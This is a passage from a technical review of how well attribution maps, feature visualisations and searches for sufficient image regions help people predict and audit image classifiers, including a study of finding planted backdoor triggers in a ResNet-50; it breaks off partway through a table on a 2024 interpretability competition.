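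They therefore also estimated the accuracy for ordinary photographs, with right and wrong answers in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, a rule of accepting answers above a fixed confidence level was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw a map were right up to 88.8% of the time. For dogs, the rule scored 81.1%, people with maps did worse, and people with the nearest photographs did best at 82.9%. Maps can therefore help on familiar objects, but a map made without the classifier helped too, so the benefit doesn't have to come from learning what the classifier used.

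The nearest photographs probably help for a similar reason. In one example, the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet. The three lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see that the answer was wrong without knowing why the network had made the mistake or whether it would repeat it.

Scores for how well a map overlaps the object poorly predicted whether the map helped people. Three such scores each had a correlation of at most 0.22 with people's accuracy for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the correlations were negligible in the other cases. In a small follow-up with machine-learning researchers, six who saw the nearest photographs averaged 76.7% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for five who saw Grad-CAM maps.

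### Synthetic images compared with photographs

Feature visualisations have also been compared with ordinary photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict how channels in Inception-V1 would respond. For each channel, participants saw some reference images that activated it strongly and some that activated it weakly. They then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought activated the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time.

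With synthetic reference images, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time. With photographs as references, they reached 92%, were more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any references, their accuracy was close to chance. A second group of participants, who saw only one strongly activating image, chose correctly 65% of the time with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that researchers had picked out as especially easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

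These results show that feature visualisations have some predictive validity. But Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by choosing new photographs with nearly the highest and lowest activations in the collection. Reference photographs also have an advantage in this task, because the new images are photographs too.

Synthetic images are meant to isolate what causes a unit to respond, so they should have the advantage when people need to identify that cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, covering a 90 × 90 pixel square in each. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

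People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, presumably because they could guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. People who saw synthetic images were right about 67% of the time. The results were similar, at 66% to 67%, for people who saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Each group had 50 people recruited online, and two of the researchers took the test and found the same pattern. Synthetic images therefore help people slightly in predicting what a change will do, but no more than photographs do, even on the task that should suit synthetic images best.

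### Larger networks and harder questions

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs for nine networks, testing 767 units and collecting more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to predict than Inception-V1. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did worse with synthetic images for every network tested with them, which excluded transformers because the researchers found no sound way to make the images for those. Synthetic images helped much more with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with an ordinary one, but photographs still helped more.

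Accuracy fell sharply when the questions became harder. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of activation, which is still a very strong response. Accuracy with synthetic images dropped almost to 50%. Accuracy with photographs also dropped substantially, and kept falling when the test photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to predict with the most extreme test photographs were not reliably easy to predict with less extreme ones.

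The theorems about a unit's maximum allow for this, and the experiment shows that the problem occurs in units that nobody has tampered with. It matters in practice because most photographs that a classifier processes activate a given unit far below its maximum.

### Why 50% is not always the right baseline

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task of choosing between two photographs. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which show almost nothing about the unit. People should then have done no better than chance, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references without knowing what the unit responds to.

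The new baselines reverse the order of the two networks. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported accuracies of 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer, but the ResNet's accuracy is 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer's is about 26 points above its own. The comparison between synthetic images and photographs is more reliable, because both kinds of reference were tested on the same units.

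*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaces the choice with two other tasks. In one, participants study a feature of the network and then click where they expect it to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in words. The researchers score a click against a RISE map of the new photograph. If $p$ is the share of the map's pixels that are weaker than the one clicked, and $p_\mu$ is the share that are weaker than the map's average, the score is

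$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, if 80% of the pixels are below average strength, a click on a pixel stronger than 90% of all pixels scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75. A click on a pixel of average strength always scores 0.5, whether the feature responds in one small spot or all over the image.

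The study covered six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled photographs had a median click score of 0.86. Four general-purpose models of the same size, trained in other ways, scored between 0.71 and 0.80. People's descriptions of the general-purpose models' features were also a poorer match for the image patches that activated those features, and agreed less with each other. Models that performed better on other tasks did not tend to score higher, which agrees with the 2023 finding that scale alone doesn't help.

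People in this study saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs and nine RISE maps for every feature, so the scores can't show which of these helped. The click score also depends on the RISE map being correct, though a second attribution method gave broadly the same ranking of models. Someone who always clicked on the main object could score above 0.5 if features tend to respond there.

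### Ratings of trust and sufficiency

Asking people what they think of an explanation is much easier than testing whether they can use it. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps from three networks to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. One network was ordinary, one was adversarially trained, and the third was adversarially trained and also smoothed its internal activity. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

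| Network | Sufficiency | Trust | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% |
| Adversarially trained and smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% |

The students gave the lowest trust ratings to the most accurate of the three networks. The other two made about twice as many mistakes, both on ordinary photographs and on the pictures of clothing that made up the rest of the test. This shows that a clearer map can raise trust in a less accurate network. It doesn't make the students' ratings unreasonable, since they judged single maps and did not know which network each came from.

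The students' comments suggest they were rating plausibility. They praised maps that matched the object better and criticised noisy ones. But Colin and colleagues found that noisy gradient maps helped people predict what the leaf classifier would do as well as any other method did. The students made no predictions, so their ratings can't show whether the smoother maps would have helped them understand the networks.

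Studies that collected both ratings and predictions found that the two often disagree. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, people were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings of how well they understood the simulated classifier were related to their prediction accuracy only when the heat maps were fully correct. People misled by a faulty map are therefore likely to have trouble noticing it, and a survey of their satisfaction is unlikely to reveal the problem.

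### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and can be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception-V1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Some researchers therefore use language models as participants. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) described a text classifier's task to a language model, showed it examples of the classifier's answers with explanations, and asked it to predict the answers for new texts without explanations. One language model worked through 24,560 combinations of classifier, explanation method and other settings for about $7. The language models ranked the explanation methods consistently, but *ConSim* presents the approach as an approximation to studies with people, not a replacement for them.

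Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that a language model can score well at predicting a classifier's answers while hardly using the explanations. The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so always giving the correct class would score 50%. A language model given only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets. To do this, it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts are hard for both to classify.

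Explanations improved the predictions only slightly, and good explanations were sometimes no better than poor ones. In one test, a classifier had to identify dentists, physicians and surgeons from short biographies. One method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another with "professor" and "faculty". The language model predicting the classifier's output scored 71.2% with either method. Explanations made a clearer difference when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the language model couldn't rely as much on its own judgement.

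If the names of the classes are replaced with labels such as "Class 1", the language model has to learn what each label means, but an explanation can then score well by revealing the class's real name. Poché and colleagues showed this with a mock explanation that only named the predicted class. It scored higher than every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier reached its answers. They recommend including this mock explanation in every such test, using more of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that the language model can't easily solve by itself.

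The language models used had at most 15 billion weights and did not reason before answering. A stronger model might make better use of explanations, but it would also be better at solving the task without them.

The same shortcut could affect tests on images, since a model that recognises animals can guess most of an accurate classifier's answers without a saliency map. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a task whose answers are harder to guess. One model describes in words what a neuron responds to, and a simulator uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each patch of an image. The simulator could still do fairly well by assuming that neurons respond to the main object. Giving it a different neuron's description would show how much of its accuracy comes from such guesses. Colin and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving human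 participants maps that did not depend on the classifier.

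## Searching for image regions that are enough for a class

People often struggle to predict how a classifier will respond to a changed photograph, but a computer can test it on hundreds of changed versions. In the earlier photograph with two patches of snow, using rounder numbers, the probability of "wolf" is 0.9 if at least one patch is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Covering one patch at a time leaves the probability at 0.9, so neither patch appears to matter, as before. A search over combinations finds that the left patch and the right patch are each enough for "wolf".

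Each answer is a sufficient region set, a set of regions that by itself keeps the class score close to its value on the whole image. The list of sets also shows how the regions combine. If the network needed both patches, the search would return a single set containing both. A saliency map could give the two patches equal brightness whether the network needed both or only one of them.

### Beam search on a 7 by 7 grid

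Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for sufficient sets in ImageNet photographs classified by a VGG network. They divided each photograph into 49 patches. If $x_S$ is the photograph with only the patches in $S$ visible, and $f_c$ is the probability of the predicted class, they wanted sets with

$$f_c(x_S) \ge 0.9\, f_c(x)$$

that fall below this threshold if they lose any patch. In the snow example the threshold is 0.81, and each patch passes it alone.

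Testing every combination of 49 patches would take about 563 trillion runs of the network. Beam search tests far fewer by keeping only the most promising sets. The wider of two versions starts with 15 sets, each containing one of the 15 highest-ranked patches of a saliency map. It extends every set with each of the 15 highest-ranked patches that the set does not yet contain. It then runs the network on the resulting sets (at most 225) and keeps the best 15. It repeats these steps until the sets reach the threshold.

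Ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the image, were enough for about 80% of the photographs when beam search chose the patches, but ten were enough for only about 50% when Grad-CAM chose them. The Grad-CAM maps could still be right, because Grad-CAM ranks patches without testing any combination, while beam search tests combinations on the network and keeps the ones that work. A map that correctly marked both patches of snow as important would use two of its ten patches where one is enough. The 80% also depends on what replaces the hidden patches. Shitole and colleagues blacked them out, and when they blurred them instead, small sets were enough for more photographs.

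Many photographs had more than one sufficient set. With the wider beam, 18% had at least two sets with no patch in common, and 31% had between two and five sets when any two could share one patch. The paper also reports averages of about two and five sets per photograph, but these don't fit its percentages. If 79% of photographs have exactly one set, the average number of sets without overlap should be about 1.2. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later review of the same group's work, uses the lower figures and reports that about 30% of images have several sets. The true share could be higher, because beam search can miss sets.

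### Showing people several sets

Shitole and colleagues display the sets in a structured attention graph. The graph has up to three sufficient sets at the top and, below each one, versions with one more patch removed, along with the network's probability for each version. To test the graph, they asked 60 students 10 questions each. Each question showed two partly covered versions of a photograph and asked which one the network would classify more confidently as the original class. Guessing would give 5 correct answers on average. Students with the graph averaged 8.6, compared with 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM maps and 5.4 for those with maps from I-GOS, a method that optimises a mask.

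This is a large gain in predictive validity, but the conditions favoured the graph. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the study used images with several sufficient sets, which a single map describes badly. The graph also listed the network's probabilities for other partly covered versions of the same photograph, and clicking on an option highlighted the related versions, so students could partly look up the answer. Without the highlighting, accuracy was 66% instead of 86%. Students made predictions only about the photograph being explained, so the study gives no evidence that the graph helps people predict the network's answers on new photographs.

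### Sufficient sets that mean nothing to people

A search over single pixels can find much smaller sets, and people usually can't recognise anything in them. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 1,024-pixel images in ten classes. Their search starts with the whole image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal least lowers the probability of the predicted class. They kept the last 5% of pixels, about 51, and set the others to the dataset's average colour.

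| Network | Pixels shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | All | 95.2% |
| The same ResNet-18 | The 5% that the search kept | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18 | A random 5% | 10.1% |
| Another ResNet-18, trained in the same way | The 5% kept for the first network | 25.8% |
| New ResNet-18, trained on kept pixels | The 5% that the search kept | 95.0% |
| New ResNet-18, trained on random pixels | A random 5% | 51.3% |

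Four people classified 100 of these sparse images and were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people shown whole images. The networks' confidence was slightly higher on the sparse images than on the originals. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for when a network classifies an image with high confidence from pixels in which people see nothing meaningful. An adversarially trained network also overinterpreted images.

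They argue that the sparse patterns are real regularities in the dataset, since a new network can learn from them and classify test images just as well. Another possible explanation is that the choice of pixels reveals the first network's answer, because the search chose the pixels of each test image by running that network on it. Rong and colleagues found a similar leak from the shapes of masks. The new network's accuracy is also almost the same as the first network's, as we would expect if it had learned to read the first network's answers from the pixels. The 25.8% in the table fits this explanation too, because a network that had not learned to do this could make little use of the pixels.

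The finding that the original network gives confident and mostly correct answers from pixels that people cannot interpret doesn't depend on this. But pixels that are enough for an answer aren't necessarily the ones the network relies on when it is given the whole image.

On ImageNet, the search saves time by using gradients to mask many pixels at once. An Inception v3 network needed on average only 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels clustered near the borders, and for a pizza they traced the plate and the table. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. However, on CIFAR-10 the faster search also favoured the edges of the images, while the slower search found different sets of pixels that were just as sufficient. The clustering on ImageNet may therefore come partly from the faster search.

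A small sufficient set may still be a useful warning sign of misclassification. Misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller sets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold. This is surprising because the networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which should make it harder for a few pixels to reach the threshold. Averaging the outputs of several networks improved accuracy and enlarged the sets. Carter and colleagues suggest that the sets grow because each network depends on different signals, and the average is only confident when several of those signals are present.

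### Greedy search and PhaseWin

Other searches rank all the regions of an image instead of returning separate sets. Chen and colleagues introduced a greedy search of this kind in 2024 and extended it to object detection in 2025. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, describe its objective. A good set of regions should produce the class when visible and remove it when hidden. If $U$ contains all the regions, the value of a set $S$ is

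$$F(S) = f_c(x_S) + \big[1 - f_c(x_{U \setminus S})\big]$$

Greedy search adds whichever region raises $F$ most, then tests all the remaining regions again, and continues until it has ranked them all.

In the snow example, the left and right patches each have a value of 0.9 + (1 − 0.9) = 1.0, while a patch of sky has 0.1 + (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. The two snow patches together have a value of 0.9 + (1 − 0.1) = 1.8, so greedy search ranks both ahead of the sky.

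Another network might need both patches, so that the probability is 0.1 when either is missing. One patch then has a value of 0.1 + (1 − 0.1) = 1.0 and the pair has 1.8, the same values as for the previous network. A user therefore cannot tell from the ranking whether one patch is enough, and has to look at the insertion curve, which jumps after the first patch if one is enough and after the second if both are needed.

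Greedy search makes $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = n(n+1)/2$ tests for $n$ regions, and each test takes two runs of the network. That is 2,550 runs for 50 regions and 10,100 for 100. PhaseWin, published in June 2026, reduces the number of runs by working in phases:

1. It tests all the remaining regions once and accepts the best.
2. It puts regions with nearly as large a gain on a shortlist, drops very weak ones and holds the rest for the next phase.
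3. It retests only the leading regions on the shortlist and accepts those that still have a large gain.
4. It starts a new phase when the gains become too small.

Gu and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer, classified correctly:

| Method | Runs per image | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | μ-fidelity (higher is better) |
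|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | not given | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.188 |
| Integrated Gradients | not given | 0.421 | 0.501 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.151 |
| Greedy search | 1,736 | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.174 |
| PhaseWin | 872 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.172 |

PhaseWin reaches 97% of greedy search's insertion score with half the runs. Both searches do much better than the gradient methods on insertion and deletion, but slightly worse on μ-fidelity, which measures how closely the fall in the classifier's score after hiding random sets of regions matches the total importance of those regions.

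Gu and colleagues also correct a common justification for greedy search. A theorem guarantees that greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible value if the objective never falls as regions are added and each region adds less as the set grows. But the objective here satisfies $F(S) = 2 - F(U \setminus S)$, so if regions had diminishing returns, they would also have increasing returns. Both can hold only if the objective is a sum of separate region values. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to networks in which regions interact. PhaseWin has its own guarantee, but it assumes that the regions form a few groups and that most of the gain comes from the first region chosen in each group.

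### TRACE

A greedy search can miss a good combination of regions because it never takes back an early choice. TRACE, described by Gu, Wang and colleagues in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (July 2026), searches directly for a set of fixed size. It divides an image into 64 regions and looks for the best eight. There are about 4.4 billion such sets, and TRACE tests at most 160.

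It uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples candidates and shifts the sampling towards the best ones. Every region starts with the same weight. In each of five rounds, TRACE draws 32 sets of eight regions, runs the network with only those regions visible, and selects the seven sets with the highest class probability. If $\hat p_i$ is the share of these seven sets that contain region $i$, the update is

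$$\tilde p_i = 0.95\,\hat p_i + 0.05 \cdot \tfrac{8}{64}, \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow 0.3\,\theta_i + 0.7 \log\frac{\tilde p_i}{1-\tilde p_i}$$

and the next round draws regions with weights $e^{\theta_i}$. A region that appears in six of the seven best sets after the first round becomes about 100 times as likely to be drawn first as one that appears in none. At the end, TRACE returns the best set it has tested, which may not be the best one possible.

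To rank all the regions, greedy search then continues from the best regions of this set. On photographs that a ResNet-101 classified correctly, this raised the insertion score from 0.841 for greedy search alone to 0.848 and cut the number of runs from about 4,080 to 3,730. Gradient maps had an insertion score of 0.466 and RISE 0.622. The deletion score worsened slightly, from 0.130 to 0.142, probably because TRACE only checks whether the visible regions are enough, not whether the network needs them. On one of the three networks tested, a simpler starting method that tries pairs of large regions did better than TRACE.

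### Ra-NEM

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, from October 2026, moves the search into training. Its method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce a ranking $a$ of all the pixels in an image, while the classifier stays fixed. In each training step it picks a random number $k$, keeps the top $k$ pixels and replaces the others with black, a blurred copy or noise. It then adjusts the second network to reduce the loss

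$$\ell = -f_c\big(x_{\text{top-}k(a+g)}\big)$$

where $g$ is random noise that makes pixels with similar ranks trade places. Because $k$ varies, the training improves the whole insertion curve instead of one point on it.

Ra-NEM took 12 to 16 minutes to train for each classifier. Once trained, it produces a map in about 0.004 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for RISE. A map's score is its insertion area minus its deletion area. Averaged over four classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, RISE 0.422, Integrated Gradients 0.374 and the plain gradient 0.294. Ra-NEM had the best score on three classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532.

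Ra-NEM can score worse on the measure it was trained on than a method that wasn't trained on it, because it predicts a ranking from what worked on its training images without running the classifier on covered versions of the new image. Its paper reports that it sometimes focuses on the wrong areas. Beam search and TRACE, by contrast, test the sets they return.

The paper proves that the ranking with the best insertion area gives the best set of every size if the best set of each size contains the best smaller ones. It acknowledges that this condition is unrealistic for many networks, and TRACE's results support that. On average, the top four regions of its eight-region sets shared only 43% of their regions with the sets it found when searching for four, though some of this difference may come from the random sampling.

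### Whether high scores are good evidence

All these methods choose regions using the network's output on partly covered images, and the insertion and deletion tests grade those regions using almost the same output. A search could therefore score well even if its regions had little to do with how the network processes the whole photograph. Partly covered images are also unlike the training photographs, and Picard and colleagues found that most of the insertion score comes from these unfamiliar images.

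The group behind beam search found this problem in its own methods. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* compares optimising a mask to creating an adversarial example, an image changed slightly to fool a network. I-GOS often found masks that covered just enough of a feature to break it. These masks scored very well on deletion but did not mark the whole feature, so the marked pixels alone were not enough for the network to recognise the class. The problem was worse at higher resolutions, which give the optimiser more freedom. To address it, the group blurred the hidden parts, added noise, made the masks smoother and optimised insertion as well as deletion.

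Coarse regions make such tricks harder, but they don't remove the doubt. In a test on 100 photographs, Gu and colleagues started greedy search from randomly chosen sets of regions and got insertion scores between 0.825 and 0.827. Ordinary greedy search, which starts from the best single region, scored 0.839, and TRACE scored 0.872. Since random starts scored almost as well as ordinary greedy search, a high score is weak evidence that the top-ranked regions are the ones that matter.

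For misclassified photographs, greedy search with CLIP ViT-L/14 found partly covered versions in which the correct class had an average probability of 0.74. Restoring regions in the order of a gradient map reached only 0.33. Either the search found real evidence that the rest of the image had outweighed, or it found an odd arrangement of regions that happened to raise the score. Running the same search for a class unrelated to the photograph would help show which explanation is right.

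Other measures only partly support the searches. The searches have lower μ-fidelity, which counts against them, though this measure tests importance values and a search produces only a ranking. Ra-NEM did best on a test of how much of the image has to be blacked out before the answer changes, with 17% for a ResNet-50, compared with 24% for RISE and 31% for Integrated Gradients. But Ra-NEM was trained on blacked-out pixels, so this test is close to its own objective. A version trained only with noise as the replacement provides better evidence. It scored 0.465 when tested with black and blurred replacements, almost the same as the 0.468 of the version trained on all three, so Ra-NEM's rankings don't depend on having trained with the replacement used in the test.

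The paper also reports that Ra-NEM passes the randomisation test, with an average rank correlation of 0.051. The values for the four classifiers range from −0.096 to 0.182, so positive and negative values partly cancel. Their absolute values average about 0.10, which is still low. But Ra-NEM could hardly fail this test, because its second network takes the classifier's internal activity as input, and random weights scramble that activity. A network trained to outline objects from the same activity would also produce different maps after randomisation.

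TRACE's strongest result is that its masks can correct wrong answers. Gu and colleagues asked two vision-language models whether an object was present in an image. When a model answered wrongly, TRACE searched for the set of ten regions, out of 64, that gave the correct answer the highest probability. Showing the model only those regions corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers (94%) for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 (96%) for LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

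This intervention shows that the hidden parts of the image contributed to the error. It is weaker evidence that TRACE found the right regions. LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++, which don't search over sets of regions, corrected 68% to 73% of the answers at some point as regions were restored in the order each method ranked them, so many of these errors are easy to correct by covering part of the image. If a model wrongly reports an object, hiding most of the picture may be enough to change its answer to "no". TRACE also picks the best of up to 160 masks, and testing 160 random masks of the same size would show how much of its success comes from the number of attempts. TRACE cannot correct answers in ordinary use, because its search requires the correct answer in advance.

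A check that doesn't rely on masked images is more convincing. The Oregon State group behind beam search applied iGOS++, the successor to I-GOS, to a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to recognise COVID-19. Some of the maps highlighted a printed character in the corner of the image. The researchers gave the network an X-ray with the chest blurred and only the character left sharp, and it still classified the image as COVID-19. Removing the characters from the data made the networks significantly better at classifying new X-rays.

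## Searching for patterns that trigger a class

iGOS++ could reveal the printed character only because the X-rays contained it. An attribution map can mark only what is in an image, and so can a search for sufficient regions. Suppose a network has learned to answer "cicada" whenever a picture contains a fork, and a tester's photographs contain no forks. Every map of those photographs could be faithful, and the tester would still not find out about the forks.

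A search over new inputs isn't limited to photographs the tester already has. It looks for anything that raises the score for the class "cicada". Activation maximisation, which adjusts an image step by step to activate a unit, is one such search. But many different inputs can raise a class score, so the search may return an ordinary cicada or static that nobody can interpret, and never find a fork that also raises the score.

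### Twelve planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how well such searches help people find a fault in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 backdoor triggers, each for a randomly chosen class, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They did this by training the network further on data in which a few images contained a trigger and were labelled as its class. About one image in 3,000 was used for each trigger, or one in 1,500 for triggers that were objects. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

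| Kind | Triggers and the answers they cause | How often they work |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley emoji: bullfrog. Clownfish: albatross. Green star on a wallet: orangutan. Strawberry on a red wolf: goose | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole photograph | Jaguar fur: vizsla (a dog). Elephant skin: ice cream. Jelly beans on a piggy bank: ruler. Wood grain on a ladle: capuchin (a monkey) | 82–100% |
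| Object that is naturally in the photograph | Fork: cicada. Apple: bucket. Sandwich: mobile phone. Donut: spoonbill (a bird) | 31–43% |

Four of the triggers work only on one class of photograph. For example, a green star changes how the network classifies a wallet but is not meant to change how it classifies a dog, because the researchers also added stars to photographs of other classes without changing their labels. The object triggers are probably the most realistic, since any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food classes in much the same way.

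### Attribution maps of images that contain a trigger

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on images that a tester would not normally have, 100 photographs with the patch triggers pasted in. They made maps for the ResNet-50 and for a VGG-19 with the same triggers, then correlated each map with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

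This measure gives higher scores to maps that fill the square evenly. If the network recognises the clownfish by its stripes, a faithful map marks only the stripes and gets a lower correlation. Occlusion covers parts of the image with a square, which tends to make its maps blocky and may account for some of its lead. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion works badly for very small features, very large ones and sets of features. Most maps in the test don't outline the trigger, but a person who saw highlights gathered on a pasted clownfish might still have become suspicious.

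### Nine searches and 1,000 people

The researchers then tested nine methods that use the network and the target class but no image containing the trigger. Four are feature visualisations. They activate either the class unit or the ten units in the previous layer that raised the class score most when strengthened. They build the image either from waves, as in the Fourier method, or with a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Adjusting a CPPN's weights changes the whole image at once, so CPPNs tend to produce smooth shapes.

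The other five methods mostly search for a patch that makes the network give the target answer when someone pastes it into other photographs:

- TABOR, designed to reconstruct planted triggers, penalises patches that are too large or scattered.
- The adversarial patch method adjusts the patch's pixels directly.
- Robust feature-level adversaries adjust the internal activity of an image generator, so the patches look more like real things.
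- A new version of that method retrains the generator, which can then produce many different patches quickly.
- SNAFUE, also new, looks for patches among natural images.

Each method produced 100 images per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's objective. For each method, 100 people looked at these images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together, bringing the total to 1,000 people.

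No method helped people choose correctly more than 49% of the time on average. SNAFUE, the CPPN visualisation of the class unit and the two versions of robust feature-level adversaries did best. TABOR and both Fourier visualisations did worst, with no convincing sign of success. Seeing the images from all the methods together helped most, but the lead over the best single method was not statistically significant.

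No method revealed the style triggers. If people guessed on those four, an average of 49% over all twelve would mean that they were right about 67% of the time on the other eight, which were patches and objects. The best searches were therefore fairly useful for patch and object triggers but useless for style triggers, a difference that the average doesn't show.

Visualising the class unit worked better than visualising the ten inner units. Casper and colleagues think this is because a network usually represents a trigger by a pattern of activity across many units, and that most of the inner units show features unrelated to it. The survey's layout may also have contributed, because people saw ten images of the class unit but only one of each inner unit, so they could easily have missed a clear picture of the trigger among the nine others.

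The CPPN and Fourier methods both maximised the same class unit of the same network, but only the CPPN images helped people find triggers. This is more troubling for anyone who reads a feature visualisation as a picture of what a network has learned, because a Fourier visualisation without a fork is very weak evidence that forks don't affect the class.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons for caution. They used only twelve triggers, and the results may depend on which wrong options appeared in each question. A multiple-choice test can also make a useless image look useful. TABOR's images looked essentially like random noise, which can happen to resemble the correct option more than the others. Someone testing a real network would not have a list of eight options to choose from.

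Planted triggers also tend to create unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding ordinary faults. This applies most clearly to the patch and style triggers, since the object triggers changed the network's answer less than half the time. The four triggers that work on a single class were also easier to search for, because the researchers optimised the images on photographs of that class.

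### SNAFUE and natural patches

A synthetic patch is often hard to put into words, and a person who does recognise something in it may be wrong about why it works. It may look like a strawberry but affect the network through a faint texture. SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings) therefore uses synthetic patches only as a guide to natural ones:

1. It makes ten synthetic patches that push photographs towards the target class.
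2. It runs these patches and 265,457 small natural images through the network and records the activity in the layer before the class scores.
3. It takes the 300 natural images whose activity is most similar to that of a synthetic patch, leaving out any for which the target is already among the network's top ten answers.
4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

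In the third step, units count for more if they respond consistently to the synthetic patches. If unit $j$ has mean activity $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over these patches, its weight is

$$w_j = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

With three patches, a unit with activities of 4, 5 and 6 gets a weight of 0.8, while a unit with activities of 0, 0 and 15 gets a weight of zero because it responded to only one patch. SNAFUE also gives more influence to the synthetic patches that fooled the network most.

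In a ResNet-18 with no planted triggers, SNAFUE found that pasting a cat onto an image of an envelope can make the network classify it as a "carton", and that pasting young children onto an image of a "bicycle built for two" can change the label to "tricycle". Anyone can check the first result by pasting in other photographs of cats, whereas a tester with a synthetic patch would first have to work out which part of the patch matters.

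But these attacks often fail. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes and kept ten patches for each pair. Only 6.9% of the patches fooled the network on at least half of the photographs. For patches cut from real pictures of the target class, the figure was 10.4%, so the task is hard even with direct evidence for the class. When the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for vehicles and other traffic objects, one natural patch in 1,000 worked on half of the photographs.

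SNAFUE also can't find a feature that is missing from its collection of natural images, and may overlook one that is there. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, the true trigger appeared in the top ten for only two of them. Other results are coherent but ambiguous, such as a set of patches that contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. Nobody could tell by looking which of these features fooled the network.

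### The 2024 competition

The network also contained four object triggers that the researchers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest with two challenges. One was to beat 49% on the survey of the 12 known triggers, and the other was to identify the secret triggers by any means. The survey places in this table come from the contest's page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

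| Entry | Method | Place in survey | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
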